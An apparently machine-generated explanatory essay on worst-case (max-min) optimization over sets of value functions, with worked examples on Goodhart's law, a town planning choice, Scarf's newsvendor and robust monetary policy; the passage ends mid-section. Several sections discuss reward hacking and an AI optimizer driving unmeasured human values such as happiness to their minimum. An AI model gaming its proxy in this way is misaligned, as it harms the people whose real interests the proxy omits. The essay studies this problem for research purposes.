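# Optimizing for the worst case over a set of possible values, and what happens when the set is wrong

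## What it means to optimize for a set of values

An optimizer is a procedure that searches a range of options for the one with the highest score. For example, a central bank uses an optimizer to tune its interest-rate rule on a model of the economy, and an engineer uses one to train a robot by reward. A value function assigns each option a score according to how good its outcome is. The true values are the value function by which people would judge outcomes after enough thought, and often nobody can write that function down.

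One proposed response is to give the optimizer many value functions instead of one. The designer chooses these functions, which form the admissible set. Under the max-min rule, the optimizer then picks the option whose lowest score across the set is highest. Whether this helps depends on what goes wrong with a single function.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

An optimizer that lacks the true values needs a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, omitting the kitchen does no harm, because no plan that scores higher on the proxy is worse for the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value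 1) scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2), but is worse for the owner. Harmless proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may follow any randomized policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), two value functions can avoid every such reversal only if they rank all policies alike or one of them is constant.

The general phenomenon is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone relies on it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which optimization can break the link between proxy and goal. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so the top proxy score is probably due in part to luck. In extremal Goodhart, a proxy that tracks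 the true values in ordinary cases stops doing so in the extreme cases that optimization selects. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that bypasses whatever tied it to the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks by rewriting them. In adversarial Goodhart, another party with different aims exploits the fact that decisions now depend on the proxy.

The extremal kind matters most for what follows. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates it with basketball. Taller people tend to play better, so height is a fair proxy for skill. But a coach who could recruit anyone in history and looked only at height would choose Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who reached 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

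The same post gives a mathematical version. It starts with a cloud of points in which proxy and true value correlate, both centred on zero, and rules out every point beyond some large circle around the centre. If a few points are drawn at random, the one with the highest proxy value will tend to have a high true value too. As the number of draws grows, the selected point moves towards the place on the circle where the proxy is highest, and the true value there is zero, which is only average. The outcome then depends on the boundary rather than the correlation. How bad the outcome gets depends on how large the gap between proxy and goal can become. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) cites a result in which strong optimization becomes first useless and then harmful as the tail of that gap grows heavier relative to the tail of the goal.

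### Why supply a set instead of one function

People may not have a single value function. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, ran an online experiment in which more than 1,300 people compared small gambles. One gamble paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day was a verb and $14 if it was not. Participants could leave a pair unranked when they did not know which gamble they preferred. In the main sample, 39% did so at least once, though only about 3% of all comparisons were left unranked. With more complex and ambiguous gambles, 76% left at least one pair unranked. It seems reasonable to expect people to leave more comparisons unranked when the stakes are harder to compare than in these simple choices about money.

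A set of utility functions (economists' term for value functions) can exactly describe a person who is undecided between some options. In a model that Robert Aumann proposed in 1962, someone prefers one option to another only if every utility function in the set ranks it at least as high. If the functions disagree about two options, the person leaves them unranked. This describes indecision well, but an optimizer still has to choose, and the max-min rule is one way to choose between unranked options. For undecided people, "true values" has to mean whatever they would endorse on reflection.

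A designer may also be unsure about values that are themselves definite. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) considers an automated adviser whose only information about a user's utility function is the bounds implied by the user's answers to some questions. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* includes in the set every utility function that fits certain stated choices and meets a general condition such as aversion to risk. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) bases the set on behaviour, including every reward function under which an observed expert comes within a fixed margin of the best possible result.

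An alternative to the max-min rule is to give each candidate a probability and maximize the weighted average. Abram Demski objects in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that a weighted average of imperfect proxies is itself an imperfect proxy. An optimizer that maximizes it may accept a terrible outcome according to one function in exchange for moderate gains on many others. Demski argues that, on a first analysis, the true function is guaranteed any influence only if it has more than half of the total weight. Stuart Armstrong, whose work Demski criticizes in the post, replied that this holds only if value is roughly linear in resources. If the true values fall steeply when some key variable is lost, the average will fall steeply too, and the optimizer will tend to protect that variable. The max-min rule doesn't need this assumption, because gains on other functions can't make up for a low score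 on one.

### The rule at work

Suppose a town must decide what to do with a riverside field, and its planners take three value functions seriously. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Housing need | Recreation | Town budget | Lowest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flats | 100 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 73 |
| Park | 20 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 53 |
| Half flats, half park | 70 | 60 | 50 | **50** | 60 |

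Flats have the highest average score. The max-min rule selects the half-and-half plan because its lowest score, 50, is higher than any other plan's lowest score. This score is the plan's guaranteed value.

The rule implicitly requires the columns to share a scale. If we multiply every recreation score by ten, the recreation function still ranks the options the same way, but flats now have a lowest score of 90 and win. Anyone who applies the rule to values must therefore decide how much a point on one function is worth in points on another, and the rule doesn't determine this.

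A related rule, minimax regret, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret under a given function is the best score available under that function minus the option's own score. In the town's case, the largest regrets are 70 for flats, 80 for the park and 40 for the half-and-half plan, so both rules pick the half-and-half plan. The two rules can disagree in other cases.

### The guarantee

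Write *A* for the admissible set, *g*(*x*) for the lowest score that option *x* gets from any member of *A*, and *c* for the option that the max-min rule chooses. Let *t* be the true values. The proof takes two lines:

If *t* is in *A*, then *t*(*c*) is one of the scores whose minimum is *g*(*c*), so *t*(*c*) ≥ *g*(*c*).

If one of the three columns holds the town's true values, the half-and-half plan is worth at least its guaranteed value of 50, and no other option has a guaranteed value that high.

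In Goodhart's law, a proxy does damage when it overrates the option that the optimizer selects. The lowest score over *A* is also a proxy, and the optimizer maximizes it, but as long as *t* is in *A*, it can underrate an option but never overrate one. The proof does not depend on how many options there are or how hard the optimizer searches, so extra optimization does not weaken the guarantee. The town does give up some upside. If housing need was the right function all along, it settled for 70 when flats would have been worth 100.

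A similar argument is well known in apprenticeship learning, a branch of machine learning in which a learner watches an expert and tries to do at least as well under a cost function it doesn't know. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) sets out the reasoning. The learner assumes that the true cost function belongs to some class, and looks for the policy whose largest excess cost over the expert, across that class, is smallest. Copying the expert gives an excess of zero under every function in the class, so the best policy has an excess of at most zero under every function, including the true one.

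The choice of benchmark can change which policy a method selects. Huang and colleagues compare two routes through a grid. The expert's route earns 100 under one reward function and 70 under another, while the alternative earns 90 under both. Apprenticeship learning keeps to the expert's route because the alternative earns less than the expert under the first function. The plain max-min rule takes the alternative because it guarantees 90, while the expert's route guarantees only 70.

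### Sets of beliefs

The members of an admissible set can be probability distributions instead of value functions. For example, suppose a gamble pays $2 on a verb and $14 otherwise, and someone will say only that the probability of a verb is between one third and one half. The expected payment is $10 if the probability is one third and $8 if it is one half. Someone who acts only when all the probabilities agree can't choose between this gamble and a sure $9, while someone who follows the max-min rule takes the $9 because the gamble's lowest expected payment is $8.

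Nielsen and Rigotti write out the two cases side by side. In a model by Truman Bewley there is one utility function and a set of probabilities; in Aumann's there is one probability distribution and a set of utilities; a later model allows both. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, speak of indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. The same mathematics serves because an expected score multiplies each possible outcome's probability by its utility and adds up the results. Hold the utilities fixed and vary the probabilities, or the reverse, and either way each member of the set assigns one number to each option. The two-line proof used nothing else. (Closed convex sets of distributions, known as credal sets, have a theory of their own as representations of belief.)

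The two kinds of doubt differ in their source and in whether evidence can remove them. Doubt about the dictionary's word will end when the word is published, but no such announcement will settle doubt about tastes. Tastes seem to account for most of the indecision in the experiment, since 36% of participants who were certain of their probability still left some pair unranked, compared with 43% of those who were unsure of it.

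### How the promise fails

Everything so far assumes that *t* is in *A*. The assumption that the truth is one of the hypotheses under consideration is called realizability, and its failure is called misspecification. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant discuss realizability for an agent that assigns probabilities to possible worlds, where it means that the agent gives the actual world at least some probability from the start. They doubt that a real agent can count on this, since the agent is a small part of the world it is trying to model. Without realizability, probabilities may oscillate forever as evidence comes in, and estimates may be arbitrarily bad. There is still a bound on how much worse a Bayesian predictor's predictions can be than those of any hypothesis it considered. But the bound covers only predictions, and the known optimality results for actions assume realizability.

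The town's set of value functions would be misspecified if, for example, flooding mattered a great deal and none of the three functions accounted for it. The half-and-half plan might then be worth only 10 by the true values, even though the rule guaranteed 50. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) makes the same point about apprenticeship learning, where the guarantee of doing no worse than the expert no longer holds if the true cost function lies outside the assumed class.

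If *A* omits the true values, its guarantee may still hold approximately. Suppose that some member *v* of *A* overrates the chosen option *c* by no more than *e*, so that *t*(*c*) ≥ *v*(*c*) − *e*. Since *v*(*c*) ≥ *g*(*c*), the outcome is worth at least *g*(*c*) − *e*. But *v* has to be close to the true values at *c*, the option that a powerful search has singled out. A member that agrees with the true values on every plan the town has tried may be far off on an untried one, so extremal Goodhart can return when the set is misspecified.

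The other failure can occur even when the set contains the true value function. Suppose a cautious planner adds a function that nobody in town holds, based only on undisturbed soil, which gives the flats 5, the park 15 and the half-and-half plan 10. All three plans now get their lowest scores from this function, so the rule switches to the park, with a guaranteed value of 15, although the park scores only 20 on housing need and the half-and-half plan scores 70. The guarantee is still true but nearly worthless, and a view that no one finds plausible has determined the choice. Minimax regret would still choose the same plan as before, because the soil function's scores differ too little to change any plan's largest regret. A far-fetched function with bigger differences between its scores could change that rule's choice too.

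A larger set is less likely to leave out the true values, but it can also lower the best value the designer can guarantee. Armstrong writes in his reply to Demski that the set of possible utilities has to be "massive enough that we're confident we didn't miss anything". Adding a function to the set can never raise an option's lowest score, however, so the best guaranteed value can only stay the same or fall. If the set contains every function with scores between 0 and 100, it certainly includes the true one, provided the true one uses that scale. But every option then has a lowest score of 0, so the rule ranks them all equally.

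Making the set larger is therefore not enough; someone has to know which functions to leave out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a related result about single proxies. Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable optimizer of almost any fixed objective over outcomes does worse than one that acts at random, unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about the true values. When each option's outcome is certain, the lowest score over a fixed set is also a fixed objective over outcomes. So under the paper's conditions, a set that includes the true values and still guarantees a good outcome would presumably have to contain that much information about them. The paper's remedy is to limit the optimizer's capability, whereas the max-min rule sets no such limit and relies entirely on the choice of the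 set.

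## Why the worst case lies at the edge of the set

When the cautious planner added a soil function that nobody in town held, that function alone determined what happened to the riverside field. In general, under the max-min rule, only the members at the edge of an admissible set determine each option's guaranteed value.

### Mixtures never set the minimum

A mixture of value functions is a weighted average of them, with positive weights that add up to one. Suppose the town's planners add every mixture of their three original functions to the set. An equal mixture of housing need and recreation gives the flats 65, the park 60 and the half-and-half plan 65. These scores are all above the plans' lowest scores under the original functions, which were 30, 20 and 50, so the lowest scores stay the same. No other mixture can change them either, because an average of several numbers is never lower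 than the smallest of them.

A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. It is compact if, roughly, it includes its own boundary and does not stretch off to infinity, which ensures that a lowest score exists. An extreme point is a member that is not a mixture of other members, such as a corner of a triangle or any point on the rim of a disc. In a compact convex set with finitely many dimensions, every member *m* is a mixture of some extreme points *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ with weights *λ*₁, …, *λ*ₖ. The score that *m* gives to an option *x* is therefore

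*m*(*x*) = *λ*₁*e*₁(*x*) + … + *λ*ₖ*e*ₖ(*x*),

which is at least as high as the smallest of the *e*ᵢ(*x*). An interior member can tie for the lowest score but can't go below it, so a designer could delete all the interior members without changing any option's guaranteed value. The proof also covers credal sets, because the expected score under a mixture of two probability distributions is the same mixture of the two expected scores.

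Suppose someone has one unit of money to divide between goods 1 and 2. Each value function in the set puts weight *t* on good 1 and 1 − *t* on good 2, so putting a share *x* into good 1 scores *tx* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *x*). If *t* ranges from 0.6 to 0.9, every function gives good 1 more weight. Someone following the max-min rule therefore puts everything into good 1, which guarantees a score of at least 0.6.

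If the range extends down to 0.45, the value of *t* that gives the lowest score depends on how the money is split. If more than half goes into good 1, the lowest score comes at *t* = 0.45 and equals 0.55 − 0.1*x*, which falls as *x* grows. If less than half does, it comes at *t* = 0.9 and equals 0.1 + 0.8*x*, which rises with *x*. The rule therefore splits the money evenly, which scores 0.5 whatever *t* is.

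How likely 0.45 is does not affect the worst-case choice. Suppose the designer gives it one chance in a million and spreads the rest evenly between 0.6 and 0.9. Putting everything into good 1 would then earn about 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 for the even split. The even split does better only if the value is 0.45, and then only by 0.05. The choice also changes abruptly when the lower limit crosses 0.5, with all the money going to good 1 above that point and an even split below it.

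### One fixed function behind the choice

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of worst-case methods, traces the approach to John von Neumann's game theory. The designer picks an option *x*, and an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, picks the member *v* of the set that scores it lowest. If the designer moves first, the highest score they can guarantee is max over *x* of min over *v* of *v*(*x*). If nature moves first, the designer can respond to nature's choice and gets min over *v* of max over *x* of *v*(*x*), which is never smaller. By the minimax theorem, the two are equal if the options and the members both form compact convex sets and the score is linear in each. Convexity of the options means the designer can divide a budget in any proportion, or draw lots between plans.

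Under the least favourable member, *v*\*, no option scores more than the common value, *V*. The max-min choice, *c*, scores at least *V* under every member, including *v*\*. So *v*\*(*c*) is exactly *V*, and *c* is one of the best options under *v*\*.

When options can't be mixed, the max-min choice may not be the best option under any weighted average of the functions. Suppose two functions score three such options (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The max-min rule picks the third, but every weighted average of the two functions gives at least 5 to one of the others. If the designer may toss a coin between the first two options, the coin toss has an expected score of 5 under both functions, so the rule picks it instead.

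Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023), in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, regard the existence of a least favourable distribution as an attraction, because it means that the robust choice also solves an ordinary problem with one known distribution. For someone worried about Goodhart's law, the same fact is a concern. The designer declined to pick a single proxy, but the chosen option still maximizes one, determined by the shape of the set. The guarantee still holds if the true values are in the set. Otherwise, *v*\* is an ordinary proxy that the optimizer has pushed to its maximum, which is the situation in which extremal Goodhart arises.

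*v*\* is also chosen for the low scores it allows, regardless of how plausible it is. The post *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* argues that any good reason for taking a minimum over utility functions is also a reason to adjust the weights in an average, which can then take trade-offs into account. The minimax theorem partly supports this, since some set of weights ranks the max-min choice highest. But a designer seems to have little reason to adopt those weights unless there is a real opponent. A commenter on the post describes such a case, in which an enemy lays landmines where a vehicle is most likely to hit them. The worst distribution of mines is then also a reasonable forecast.

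The least favourable member is not always at the edge of the set. When *t* ranges from 0.6 to 0.9, it is *t* = 0.6, at the edge. When *t* ranges from 0.45 to 0.9, it is *t* = 0.5, in the interior, because the designer's best result is lowest at that weighting. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, study a forecaster who announces probabilities and whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. They show that for closed convex sets of distributions, under very general conditions, the least favourable member is the one with the highest entropy, or the most spread out. If the forecaster assumes nothing about a six-sided die, that member makes all six faces equally likely and lies in the middle of the set.

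This is consistent with the result about extreme points. The forecast of one sixth for each face has the same expected penalty under every possible distribution, so the extreme points tie with the interior points. Likewise, the even split between two goods scores 0.5 for every *t*.

Maximizing *v*\* alone can also be worse than following the max-min rule. At *t* = 0.5 every division of the money scores 0.5, so an optimizer given only this function might put everything into good 2, which earns just 0.1 if *t* turns out to be 0.9. The max-min rule allows only the even split. The other members of the set therefore protect the designer when *v*\* has several best options, but add nothing when it has only one.

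Not every worst case for the chosen option is a least favourable member of the set. At *t* = 0.9 the even split earns only 0.5, but a designer who knew that *t* was 0.9 could switch to good 1 and earn 0.9. Shafiee and colleagues found that this difference was visible in an image-classification task. They computed one distribution of altered images that was worst for the finished classifier and another that was least favourable. Images from the first could fool only an algorithm, while the least favourable ones could fool a person too.

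### What no member mentions

Suppose the designer has overlooked a good 3, so its weight is zero in every member of the set, and *t* ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The max-min rule puts half the money into good 1 and half into good 2, which guarantees 0.5 if the true weights are in the set. If the true weights are instead 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, this division is worth only 0.30, less than the 0.33 from an equal three-way split.

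Letting *t* range from 0 to 1 wouldn't change the rule's choice or its guarantee. The values assigned to goods 1 and 2 would vary more across the set, but every member would still assign no value to good 3. Widening the set would help only if it added members that assign some value to good 3, which the designer hasn't thought of.

The previous section bounded the damage using a member that was close to the true values at the chosen option, but nobody knows in advance which option that will be. A more general bound considers every option the optimizer could reach. Call the most that a member overrates any of these options, compared with the true values, that member's gap. Let *e* be the gap of the nearest member, the one with the smallest gap. That member overrates no reachable option by more than *e*, so the earlier argument applies whichever option the rule chooses, and the outcome falls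 short of its guaranteed value by at most *e*.

In the example with three goods, the nearest member of the set puts equal weight on goods 1 and 2. Those weights are each 0.2 too high, and its weight on good 3 is too low, so *e* is 0.2. The lower bound on the true value is therefore 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is exactly the true value of the division.

The bound weakens as an optimizer becomes more capable, because *e* is a maximum over reachable options, and adding options can only raise a maximum. For example, a stronger optimizer might learn to run down an existing stock of good 3 and turn each unit it removes into a unit of money to spend on goods 1 and 2.

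| Units of good 3 removed | Guaranteed value | Gap *e* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 6.2 | −0.7 |

The rows use the same value functions and differ only in how far the optimizer can go. As that range grows, the worst-case guarantee improves but the actual outcome gets worse.

### A model of omitted attributes

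*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this problem for a single proxy. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase at once, and each has a lowest possible level. A robot optimizes a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest.

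If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an ignored attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. When the system optimizes a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement quality, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The paper reports that utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever pair of attributes the proxy includes. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If attributes can't go below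 zero, the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which lowers total utility to about 14.

The result extends to the max-min rule when no function in the set depends on any attribute outside the same list. If each of finitely many functions increases whenever a listed attribute increases, so does the lowest of their scores. That lowest score is then also a proxy based on the listed attributes, and the optimizer will still drive the other attributes to their minimum. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* gives the example of an AI whose target depends only on world GDP and human survival. No function of those two variables rewards human happiness, so a set of all such functions doesn't reward it either.

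Driving an attribute to its minimum isn't necessarily disastrous, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which it is. The main condition, compactness, roughly means that for any chosen level of utility, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than that level. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns to each attribute are enough to ensure compactness. If it holds and some ignored attribute can fall low enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings true utility below any given level.

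The example in the table above doesn't satisfy compactness. If the proxy had listed only good 3, the robot could have reduced good 1 to get more good 3, and true value would have risen forever. When returns don't diminish, the harm depends on which attribute the designer left out.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that compactness is the wrong condition. The condition fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, yet optimizing a proxy can still do harm in such a world. It can also hold when the proxy does no harm, because the lowest level of an ignored attribute may not be very low. In Neth's example, true utility is happiness *x* plus beauty *y*, and the proxy is happiness alone. Both *x* and *y* must be nonnegative and satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Optimizing the proxy gives about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which lowers utility for someone who started with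 3 of each but raises it slightly for someone who started with 2 of each.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which depends on the starting point. It holds when some ignored attribute is above its minimum today and every reachable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Optimizing the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they were at the start. The example with three goods meets this condition if the person starts from the equal split, worth 0.33, because every division that leaves out good 3 is worth at most 0.30. The condition seems easier to check than compactness, since it only requires judging whether the present level of something unmeasured is worth keeping. But it can't be used to predict how soon the harm arrives, and Neth notes that the results concern only the long run.

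One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is to hold every ignored attribute fixed, so that gains on a suitably chosen proxy are real gains. Another is for a person to watch the robot and replace the proxy at regular intervals. But the plan with the best worst case is to switch the robot off at once, for a gain of zero, because the set of possible robots includes one that destroys an enormous amount of an ignored attribute for a tiny improvement in a listed one, before any supervisor could react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore exclude robots that waste resources. With those robots excluded, a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources guarantees some improvement near the starting state, and the person can update it as the state changes. Neth replies that identifying these attributes requires measuring the true utility, which the proxy was supposed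 to avoid.

### Scarf's stock order

Optimizing for the worst case can also mean doing nothing in one of the oldest problems in the field. In 1958 Herbert Scarf considered a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and standard deviation of demand. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, which has the same title as the 2019 review, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit Scarf with pioneering the use of the max-min rule on sets of probability distributions.

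Suppose a newsvendor buys copies for 5.50, sells them for 10 and can't return the unsold ones. Demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 100. The admissible set contains every distribution on non-negative demand with that mean and standard deviation. One of them is a coin flip between 0 and 200 customers. Under it, each copy in an order of up to 200 sells half the time and brings in 5 on average, which is 0.50 less than it cost. The coin flip is the least favourable member, and the max-min order is zero.

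More generally, Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, set out Scarf's solution in terms of the profit margin *η*, which is one minus the ratio of cost to price. With mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the max-min order is zero if *η* is below *σ*²/(*μ*² + *σ*²). Above that threshold it is

*μ* + (*σ*/2)(2*η* − 1)/√(*η*(1 − *η*)).

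The newsvendor's margin is 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, so the order is zero.

Suppose demand actually follows an exponential distribution, a smooth curve on which small numbers of customers are more likely than large ones. With a mean of 100, it also has a standard deviation of 100, so it belongs to the set. The best order is then about 60 copies, of which 45 sell on average. Its expected profit is about 121, while the max-min order earns nothing.

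The max-min order also jumps, as the division between two goods did. If the cost falls from 5.50 to 4.50, the margin rises to 0.55 and the order goes from zero to about 110 copies. The best order under exponential demand would rise only from about 60 to about 80. At the lower cost, the max-min order does fairly well under exponential demand, with an expected profit of about 172 compared with a maximum of 191.

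Das and colleagues quote Wang, Glynn and Ye's complaint that Scarf's worst case is unrealistic and that guarding against it may mean doing badly in likelier cases. The worst case looks artificial because it lies at an extreme point of the set. When a set fixes only the mean and standard deviation, each extreme point puts all the probability on at most three values, so no smooth distribution can be one. Kuhn and colleagues add that very different distributions can share the same mean and standard deviation, and that data could safely rule some of them out.

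Scarf's rule does much better when demand varies less. For a mean of 50 and a variance of 50, Scarf found that the max-min order was very close to the best order under a bell-shaped curve for margins between 0.05 and 0.95. In that case, the rule orders nothing only when the margin is below about 0.02. The zero order therefore results from a thin margin and widely varying demand together, and it would be unfair to treat it as typical of the method.

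Das and colleagues also argue that the size of the order matters in practice, however odd the worst case looks. They show that, whatever the price and cost, Scarf's order is the best one for a single distribution with a lump of probability at zero and a smooth tail. This distribution has infinite variance, so it lies outside the set whose worst case it reproduces. Scarf's order is most useful when margins are high and running out of stock is expensive. In numerical tests at high margins, they mixed a small amount of a distribution with rare, very large values into an exponential or similar distribution. The robust order then outperformed the order that was best for the original distribution.

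A designer who finds the coin flip implausible can change the set. Some methods replace its hard edge with a penalty on implausible members, as in certain work on monetary policy. Others include only members within some distance of a reference, as in the analysis of quantilizers, which uses balls around a proxy. Das and colleagues describe a more direct approach, taken by Popescu and others, which requires the demand distribution to be symmetric or to have a single peak, though Scarf's simple formula is then lost in most cases.

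One such limit for the newsvendor is to assume that larger demands are never more likely than smaller ones, except that there may be extra probability at exactly zero. This rules out the coin flip. The least favourable member of the set now gives zero demand with probability one third and otherwise spreads demand evenly between 0 and 300. Under that distribution, the expected profit from *q* copies is 1.167*q* − *q*²/90. The max-min order is 52.5 copies, which guarantees an expected profit of about 31.

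| Assumption behind the order | Copies | Profit if demand is exponential | Profit if demand is a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falling curve as well | 52.5 | 120 | −26 |
| Exponential demand | 60 | 121 | −30 |

The extra assumption recovers almost all of the profit under exponential demand without the newsvendor having to know the exact curve. But the guaranteed profit of 31 now holds only if the curve really falls. If most copies go to a single hotel that either takes its usual bulk order or cancels it, demand could be much closer to the coin flip, and the newsvendor would lose money on average.

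## Robust monetary policy and the dispute over extreme models

The newsvendor reached a sensible order only by adding an assumption about the shape of demand, and the max-min rule does not determine whether to add it. Economists who study monetary policy have argued over a similar problem since about 2000. A central bank sets interest rates using a model it knows is partly wrong, and it wants a policy that still works if the economy behaves somewhat differently. Economists disagree about which other models the bank should guard against.

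### The case for the worst case

The best argument for the max-min rule starts from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in urn B. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball drawn from the chosen urn has that colour. Researchers have found people who don't mind which colour they bet on, but who prefer betting on urn A to betting on urn B. No single probability fits these choices, because someone who is indifferent between the colours in urn B must give each a probability of one half, which would make urn B as good as urn A.

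Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the pattern with a set of probabilities in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989). If someone takes seriously every probability between 0.4 and 0.6 of drawing black from urn B, the lowest expected payment is $40 for each bet on urn B and $50 for each bet on urn A.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this way of choosing from axioms about preferences. Several are standard, such as that a person can rank all gambles consistently. The distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that someone who is indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B gives an even chance of winning, whatever the mix of colours in the urn. The mixed bet is therefore worth $50, although a bet on either colour alone is worth only $40.

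Standard expected utility theory rules out this gain. Its independence axiom requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes their ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker axiom, certainty-independence, requires this only when the third gamble is a sure thing, which can't hedge against anything. They prove that a person's preferences satisfy their axioms exactly when the person ranks each gamble by its lowest expected utility over some credal set. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all gambles.

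This set describes the person's preferences and need not contain every possible distribution. Someone who values a bet on urn B at $40 has a set of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, and someone who values it at $50 has a set containing only 0.5. Only someone who considers the bet worthless has the full range from 0 to 1. All three satisfy the axioms. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) uses an earlier result to recover such a set from choices. A distribution belongs to the set if the person is at least as cautious as someone who simply believes that distribution.

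The axioms therefore don't guarantee that the set contains the true distribution. If urn B actually holds 90 red balls, a bet on black is worth $10, whatever minimum the first person calculates from their set. Gilboa and Schmeidler offer a second interpretation, in which the set contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem. Their axioms then support a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950, but someone still has to know which distributions are possible.

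### A central bank that distrusts its model

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from a single baseline model. QuantEcon's online lecture *Robustness* describes their method as a contest with an imaginary opponent who changes the model to hurt the decision-maker. According to the lecture, the decision-maker imagines this opponent to find a policy that works well across a range of models, not out of paranoia.

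Let *q* be the baseline distribution over outcomes and *u* the utility of each outcome. The opponent may replace *q* with another distribution *p*, but pays a penalty that depends on how different the two are. The measure of difference is relative entropy, *R*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), which is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The bank gives each policy the score

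*V* = min over *p* of [E*ₚ*(*u*) + *θR*(*p*‖*q*)]

and chooses the policy with the highest score. A large *θ* makes changes expensive for the opponent, so it represents a bank that mostly trusts its model.

To find the opponent's best choice, define a new distribution *p*\* = *q*e^(−*u*/*θ*)/*Z*, where *Z* is the sum of *q*e^(−*u*/*θ*) over all outcomes. Substituting it into the expression in brackets gives

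E*ₚ*(*u*) + *θR*(*p*‖*q*) = *θR*(*p*‖*p*\*) − *θ* ln *Z*.

Relative entropy is never negative, so the right-hand side is smallest when *p* = *p*\*, and the score is then −*θ* ln *Z*. The opponent multiplies each outcome's baseline probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This is called exponential tilting.

Suppose the baseline model gives a 1% chance of a loss of 100 and otherwise no loss.

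| *θ* | Probability of the loss after tilting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1% | −1.0 |
| 50 | 7% | −3.1 |
| 20 | 60% | −18.1 |

At *θ* = 20, the bank would accept a certain loss of 18 to avoid a gamble with an average loss of 1. If the possible loss were 200 instead of 100, the same *θ* would raise its probability to 99.6%. The right *θ* therefore depends on the scale of the losses. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to Ambiguity and Model Misspecification in Dynamic Stochastic Environments*, raise the general problem of how to calibrate such parameters and carry them from one setting to another.

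The penalty removes the fixed boundary of the admissible set, but the worst case still lies on the boundary of an implied set. At *θ* = 20, the tilted distribution has a relative entropy of about 2.09 from the baseline, and it is the worst of all distributions whose relative entropy is no greater than that. If another were worse, the opponent could have lowered expected utility further without incurring a larger penalty.

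### What Svensson and Sims object to

Svensson (2000), in *Robust Control Made Simple*, works through the max-min rule in a small model of inflation. Next period's inflation equals *γ* times current inflation, plus *α* times the output gap, plus a random shock. The output gap is the difference between output and its sustainable level. The bank sets the gap to −*f* times inflation, so a larger *f* is a stronger response. It dislikes variation in both inflation and output, with a weight *λ* on output. Its expected loss is the variance of the shock times

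(1 + *λf*²) / (1 − (*γ* − *αf*)²).

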